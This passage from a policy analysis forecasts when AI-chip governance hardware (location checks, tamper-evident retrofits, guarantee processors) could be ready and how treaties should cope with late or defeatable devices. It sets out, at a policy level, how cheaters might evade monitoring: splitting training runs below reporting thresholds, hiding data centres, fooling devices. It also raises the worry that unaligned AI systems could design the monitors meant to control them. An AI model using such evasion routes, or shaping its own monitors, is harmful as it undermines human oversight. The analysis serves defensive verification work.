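A government without a baseline can still work backwards from what buyers would accept. Petrie and Aarne think developers would tolerate a cost increase of up to 5 percent under regulation. To have an 80 percent chance of staying within that limit, a research-stage design needs an estimated cost of no more than 5 ÷ 3.3, or about 1.5 percent, which is roughly $570 on a chip that sells for $37,500. If engineers estimate at this stage that their device will add 4 percent, it will more likely than not exceed the limit.

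Location software does have a baseline, because IAPS estimated that it would cost at most $1 million. Past IT projects suggest a median cost (P50) close to that and a roughly 11 percent chance of exceeding $2 million. Since nobody has written a final business case for such a scheme, a budget of $2 million to $3 million would be more prudent and still very small.

### How well will it work?

A simple measure of performance is the share of chips a device covers multiplied by the chance that its security guarantee holds. If designers aim for 95 percent on both, the target is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. If the device instead covers 70 percent of chips and its guarantee has an 80 percent chance of holding, performance is 0.56, which is 34 percentage points below the target.

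The 80 percent figure could be right even if no part of the device is bad. Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for a guarantee processor, and eight of them concern resistance to attack, secure updates and the absence of backdoors. If each of the eight had an independent 97 percent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be 78 percent. For a 95 percent chance of meeting all eight, each would need a chance of about 99.4 percent.

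The inputs below are judgments, apart from the design goal. The last row, for new chips, uses the calculation that follows the table.

| Device and opponent | Coverage | Chance the guarantee holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design goal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Location software, against smugglers | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Location software, against a state | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Retrofit with regular inspections, against a state | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
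| Retrofit without inspections, against a state | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Fully tamper-proof new chips after four years, against a state | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

For new chips, both inputs change over time. Coverage rises as new chips replace old ones, but the chance that nobody has broken the design falls. Suppose the world's computing power doubles every ten months, every chip sold has the new functions, and attackers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a serious, unpatchable flaw.

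| Years after launch | Share of computing power covered | Chance the design is unbroken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Performance peaks at about two-thirds in the third year and then declines, so a treaty would need a stronger generation of chips on the way before the first had fully spread. The 10 percent annual rate is a guess between the poor record of commercial enclaves and the much better record of the best sealed key-storage devices. At 5 percent, performance would peak at 0.79.

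These averages don't show that incomplete coverage and a failed guarantee pose different risks. If coverage is 70 percent, a treaty partner knows that the other 30 percent of chips need some other form of monitoring. A failed guarantee may affect every chip of that design at once, and the partner may not find out. An average of 0.56 therefore means an 80 percent chance of a system that covers 70 percent of chips and a 20 percent chance of one that covers none. Raising coverage to 95 percent would increase the average to 0.76, compared with 0.67 from raising the chance that the guarantee holds to 95 percent, but a government that fears an undetected, total failure should still spend first on security.

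### How does this compare with prediction markets?

Few people have published probabilities for governance hardware, and the markets that exist are tiny. Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* had only three traders by May 2026. It gave these chances:

| Event | Market's probability |
|---|---|
| Fully tamper-evident or tamper-proof AI hardware on sale before 2030 | 50% |
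| US location-verification requirement before 2028 | 34% |
| US–China AI treaty involving governance hardware by 2030 | 34% |
| EU hardware requirement for market access before 2029 | 24% |

We can use the formula to test the first of these. If a funded effort starts in January 2027, a retrofitted tamper-evident unit has about a 61 percent chance of being ready within three years. If the effort starts a year later, the chance drops to about 30 percent. So 50 percent is reasonable only if serious work begins very soon or an existing start-up is already well advanced. Fully tamper-proof chips would have about a 2 percent chance, even with a start in January 2027.

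The market's 34 percent probability of a US location requirement now looks too low. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence bill, and that Congress had passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

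Suppose the defence bill has a 95 percent chance of becoming law, and its final text has a 90 percent chance of including the Chip Security Act. The act would let the Commerce Department rely on audits, so suppose the result has a 70 percent chance of counting as a location requirement. Multiplying the three gives about a 60 percent chance that all of this happens.

Other markets add little information. Manifold's *Chip Security Act becomes law in 2025* resolved to "no", an example of legislation running late too. Struct's *Will Export-control chip security become law this year?* covers a similar question for 2026, but only seven people had traded on it, for a total of $46.

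### What should change the forecast?

The forecast should change substantially if a working prototype can inspect all of a chip's traffic inside a sealed enclosure, in a real server and to a final specification. That would justify replacing *D* with the builders' estimate of the time remaining and cutting the P50 cost multiplier from 2.3 to about 1.3. A box that measures a chip's power use is little evidence that engineers can do this. Ansari cites a RAND analysis which found that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. If a chipmaker showed that it could protect those counters from the owner, part of the development work would be unnecessary.

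New research funding is a weaker sign that hardware will arrive soon. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, seeks designs and prototypes that could be in use within one to five years, and favors firmware and retrofits over new chips. Grants like these could start development of a retrofit, but they would not add anything to a chipmaker's next product.

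When a red team finds no flaws, the result is stronger evidence if the team is good at finding them. Suppose the chance that a guarantee holds is 80 percent, and a strong team would find a serious flaw 60 percent of the time if one existed. If the team finds nothing, the chance rises to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4), or 91 percent. A weak team that would find only 20 percent of such flaws raises it to 83 percent. A public report should therefore include how long the team had, what equipment it used and whether it could take the device apart. CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding flaws in the security hardware of today's AI chips, which would produce evidence before anyone builds a new device.

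A flaw in the firmware may delay the hardware by only a few weeks. A flaw in the circuits should add at least one chip generation to the forecast, and if it comes from the basic design, development may have to start again.

For new chips, a chipmaker's commitment would be the most informative sign, because the forecast has no start date until a chipmaker starts work. In that commitment, the chipmaker should name the chip generation that will include the functions and say whether every chip in it will have them. Forecasters should update only slightly on private assurances, like those Nvidia reportedly gave Congressman Bill Foster about location tracking. If a chipmaker made such a commitment and then left the functions out of that generation, forecasters should push the date back by a full generation and raise *m*, since whatever caused the first delay would probably affect the next generation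 too.

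## How should policies allow for late or weak hardware?

On the central forecasts, an effort funded from January 2027 would produce a retrofitted tamper-evident unit in 2029 and put protected new chips into wide use in 2034. Some forecasters expect AI to advance much faster than that. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

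If they are right, almost none of the hardware will be ready. A retrofit begun in January 2027 has about a 3 percent chance of being finished by the end of that year, or 19 percent if AI speeds up the design work.

| Event | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | 2027 |
| Location checks, if Congress acts in December 2026 | 2028 |
| Retrofitted tamper-evident unit | 2028–2030 |
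| Chipmaking spreads too widely to control (Ansari) | 2032–2036 |
| New chips, used with inspections | 2033–2036 |
| New chips, fully tamper-proof | 2036–2043 |

AI forecasts can change quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By November the same group estimated that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which had less than a 4 percent chance of happening under its own models. New evidence could also move forecasts back. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that many people are sceptical, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. A retrofit would probably be ready by then, but protected new chips would still be years away.

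The 2027 forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, as a treaty would. If governments want a treaty before superhuman AI researchers exist, they will have to start it with the checks they already have, and hardware would make the restrictions more precise later. Superhuman AI researchers might design the devices faster, but Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such systems, so governments would be relying on monitors designed by the kind of AI they wanted to control.

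In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change more slowly, at a pace set by people and organisations. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their tests.

The slower view allows more time for governance hardware, but not as much as it might seem, because the slow institutions that delay AI's effects would also have to write standards, certify devices and negotiate with rivals. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put more weight on making society resilient to AI's harms than on restricting who has it. On their view, delays in the hardware do less damage, but the hardware is also less valuable even if it arrives on time.

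### Which policies need new devices?

A stricter policy can need less governance hardware. A treaty that limits training needs the most, because its monitors must distinguish permitted from forbidden computing, while monitors of a full halt only have to check that the chips are off.

| Policy | Tools available now | If the device is three years late | If a cheater can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
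| Export enforcement | Licences, audits, tips | More chips go abroad without location checks | Smuggled chips appear to be where they should be |
| Domestic reporting | Cloud billing records, customer checks | Regulators keep relying on companies' own figures | A dishonest company under-reports, but auditors or staff may expose it |
| Treaty limiting training | Inspectors, cameras, seals | The parties accept weaker checks, more intrusive ones or idle chips | Forbidden training continues behind clean reports |
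| Full halt | Power cuts, meters, inspectors | Little changes at declared sites | Inspectors and ordinary meters may still notice |

For export enforcement, the harm from a delay depends on how much smuggling continues. One very uncertain estimate is that 450,000 chips were smuggled over 2024 and 2025. At that rate, another 675,000 would leave without location checks during a three-year delay, although the checks would not have caught all of them. A device that smugglers can fool does limited harm if investigators keep following other leads, but more if the government cuts their budget because the device has stopped raising alarms.

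Ansari finds that domestic regulation can work with existing tools. The European Union already places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check the totals that companies report. Software can identify AI training in cooperative cloud data centres with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to evade it. A developer could also split a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations into 58 runs of 10^22, each below a reporting threshold. Late hardware would leave these gaps open. Hardware that a company manages to defeat is a less serious problem under domestic regulation than under a treaty, since a regulator can demand records and punish a company that lies.

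A treaty limiting training has no such authority to rely on. Ansari recommends building domestic rules first, then bilateral enforcement, and finally a multilateral treaty, whose hardware will take longest. This sequence is sensible if governments have time, but it is little help if the dangerous systems arrive in 2027.

### What devices in declared data centres cannot see

Even a flawless device delivered on time monitors only the chips it is attached to. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden data centres is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

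How much this matters depends on the treaty's limit. The times below assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak.

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Time to reach 10^25 operations | Time to reach 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 days | 9 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 9 months | 79 years |
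| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 years | 790 years |

The four treaty proposals that specify a ban on large training runs set the limit between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. A hidden site with 10,000 chips could break a treaty with the strictest limit in three days, but would be a minor problem under the loosest. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that actively tried to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Better algorithms will make the problem worse, because they reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model and so lower the limit.

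A full halt would also miss untraced chips. Policies should therefore not assume that a monitoring device will solve verification once it arrives, and governments might do more good by spending some of the hardware money on tracing chips. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

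### Paying for development before anyone needs it

Funding development early is cheap compared with waiting for a late device. Suppose a treaty keeps a million chips switched off until a retrofit can monitor them, and each chip could otherwise earn $2 an hour. Their owners would lose $48 million a day, or about $17.5 billion a year. Developing the retrofit could probably be done for $100 million, which equals about two days of those losses. Even if such a treaty had only a 1 percent chance of being adopted, having the device ready three years sooner would save about $500 million in expectation.

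The calculation somewhat overstates the benefit of early funding, because money spent before anyone agrees on a specification may produce the wrong device. Funding work that many treaties could use is safer. Scher and Thiergart list several projects that need an early start, including guarantee processors, data centres that both sides trust, and chips that can run AI models but not train them. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and red-teaming.

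*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government takes over the development of human-level AI. One of its recommendations is that the government's project include a dedicated effort to develop verification technology, including hardware, and to work with other countries on standards. Working with other countries is essential because a rival would have good reason to distrust a monitor that came out of an American programme to build the most powerful AI first.

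Governance hardware could also be misused. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraints could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. A government that built an off-switch for a treaty could use it against a domestic critic or a foreign customer. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and that safeguard has to be part of the design from the start.

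### Deadlines that depend on tests

Ansari advises governments to fund research on immature devices and not to legislate as if they already existed, because rules that nobody can enforce damage a regulator's credibility. Short deadlines could easily produce such rules. According to the date forecasts, a retrofit required by law within two years would have about a 30 percent chance of being finished on time. The chance would rise to about 80 percent with four years and 90 percent with five.

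A legislature could instead set a deadline that runs from the date the device passes a test. For example, the law might require operators to install the device within 18 months after an independent team, given six months, sample devices and a proper laboratory, has failed to forge a report. The law should also cover what happens if a later team succeeds, since researchers have typically broken commercial enclaves within about a year or two of release. Operators might then have to return to more frequent inspections until the maker fixes the flaw.

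The drawback is that anyone who dislikes the rule can delay the test. A chipmaker might withhold documents or keep submitting devices that are not quite ready. The interim rules therefore need to be more burdensome than the device. Operators who have to host inspectors at their own expense until a device passes will want it to pass. Intermediate milestones also help, as they did with the American railways, because a regulator can penalise a missed prototype deadline long before the final date.

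### Starting with people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on devices: security features on the chips, network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters. Until research makes substantial progress, these can probably be circumvented. The other layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which rely on people and could provide some assurance with little preparation.

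Physical access can also replace some missing technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stay there. This would be intrusive but affordable. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, which was probably too low. Stationing ten inspectors at each of 1,000 sites, at $200,000 per inspector, would cost $2 billion a year.

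Inspectors could then enforce a fairly crude technical limit. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data. Training a large model across many groups would be much harder. At two bytes per parameter, one full exchange of updates for a model with 100 billion parameters is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days at one megabyte a second.

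This limit will weaken as developers learn to train with less communication. INTELLECT-1, which was trained on computers far apart from one another, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. At that pace, a 100-billion-parameter model would still need almost 90 megabytes a second, so a limit of one megabyte a second leaves a wide margin today, though compressing the updates would narrow it.

Whistleblowers are harder to assess because the chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If 200 people know and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is only 18 percent. A state would also choose loyal people and threaten them, so the real chances could be much lower. AI lowers them further by reducing the number of engineers a secret project needs.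 A treaty that relies on people at first should therefore not plan to do so for a decade.

### Switching off what nobody can verify

The fourth response is to make the owner bear the consequences of late hardware. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, monitors watch every chip in a controlled facility. If the monitors cannot tell what some of the chips are doing, the operator powers those chips off and the monitors confirm that they stay off. Closing the whole facility is the last resort.

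A shutdown can be checked with very simple equipment. A cheater who defeats a guarantee processor can hide forbidden training among permitted work, but it is hard to explain why a data centre that is supposed to be shut down is drawing ten megawatts. Shutdowns also give chip owners a strong reason to develop better monitors, because each improvement lets them turn more chips back on.

In the earlier example, the lost computing would cost $17.5 billion a year for every million chips. Hospitals, banks and other businesses not involved in dangerous training would also lose services. A government may refuse to impose such a shutdown. None of the five past monitoring programmes shut down the activity it was meant to monitor when the equipment was late, and AI companies are more important to the economy than most of the industries involved.

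A partial version is more believable. The parties could let each country run as many chips as the monitors can currently verify, starting with those that serve existing models, and raise the allowance as devices pass their tests. Rivals would argue about the allowance, and a country with more verifiable chips would gain an advantage. But a delay would reduce the available computing by a known amount, and governments would not have to choose between abandoning the treaty and abandoning the checks.

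### Can a firm mandate bring the technology forward?

The main argument against waiting until tests show the hardware is ready is that companies develop some technologies only because a law requires them to. In what scholars call technology-forcing regulation, the government sets a standard that existing products cannot meet and relies on penalties to make companies invent something that can.

Its best-known success is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by the 1975 model year. American carmakers said they could not do it. Regulators granted a one-year delay but imposed interim limits, and most new American cars had catalytic converters in 1975. Cars did not have to meet the full standards for both pollutants until 1981. The law's original deadline was too optimistic, but the policy still succeeded, because without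 it the converters would probably have arrived much later.

California tried something similar in 1990. It required 2 percent of the cars that large manufacturers sold there in 1998 to produce no emissions, rising to 10 percent in 2003. Batteries were not good enough, and in 1996 the state dropped the early targets. The mandate still encouraged work on electric cars, but they did not sell in large numbers until many years later.

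Regulators could check compliance with the emissions rules by measuring a car's exhaust on a test stand, so a converter that did not work would fail unless the company cheated on the test. Honda also undermined the claim that the 1975 limits were impossible to meet by demonstrating an engine that met them without a converter. Governance hardware is harder to check because no test can measure its resistance to attacks that nobody has invented yet. Under a firm deadline, a chipmaker could deliver a cheap device on time that passes the required tests, and leave others to find its weaknesses.

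Mandates are therefore better suited to the measurable parts of a device. A law could reasonably set a date by which every new chip must answer a location ping, keep a signed log, or include a connector for a future monitor. The connector is especially useful because it would shorten a later retrofit, even if nobody yet knew which monitor to attach. Security approval should depend on hostile testing, with no deadline for the regulator to accept the result.

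### Pessimism as an excuse

The forecast that protected chips will not be widespread until 2034 assumes that work begins in January 2027, and each year of postponement delays widespread use by another year. Companies that oppose regulation can still quote the forecast as a reason not to start now. Ansari's estimate that control over chipmaking may weaken between 2032 and 2036 strengthens the case for starting soon, because governments need that control to get the devices into new chips.

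The forecasts could also be too pessimistic, particularly about software. If so, a rule that takes effect when a device passes its test would just start earlier. Regulators should still make companies provide evidence for claims that something is infeasible. They could require a chipmaker to give documentation and samples to an independent laboratory, and treat a refusal as grounds for imposing the interim rules.

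### Deterrence or false confidence?

Weak verification can be worth having if governments add it to their other checks rather than replace those checks with it. Suppose interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence each have an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a violation. Together they have a 66 percent chance. Adding a device with an independent 80 percent chance raises this to 93 percent.

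| | Device works | Cheater has defeated the device |
|---|---|---|
| Device alone | 80% | 0% |
| Device plus the three human layers | 93% | 66% |

The top right cell is the dangerous one, and budget pressure pushes governments towards it, because paying for interviews and intelligence looks wasteful once the device reports that all is well. Politicians who signed the treaty will also be tempted to exaggerate how well the device works. A treaty could guard against this by requiring a minimum level of human checking for several years after installation, and by requiring that what each red team was able to do be published.

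Whether a weak device deters cheating depends mainly on who is cheating. A smuggler may decide that the risk is too high, but a state can rehearse its attack in advance. A treaty should therefore not relax other safeguards on the basis of an untested device.

### What the newest proposals assume

Britain's latest proposal does not depend on any particular hardware. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves good purposes and stays out of the wrong hands.

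Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "verification" meant independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Experts can start work as soon as the labs let them in, so the proposal avoids promising hardware that does not exist.

The weakness of relying on embedded experts is that they see only the labs that admit them. They could check whether a cooperative company tests its models properly, but would not find a secret government project or a hidden data centre. That may be acceptable for an agreement on transparency. If the compact later limited training, it would need the inspections, chip tracking and eventually the devices that it now leaves out. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international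 standards before the next G20 meeting. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing a domestic AI law, so the checks are unlikely to be tried in Britain first.

In the United States, the Chip Security Act also leaves the choice of technology open, and even allows audits alone. Both governments have so far avoided relying on a device that hasn't been built, but neither has said what it would do if it came to need one.
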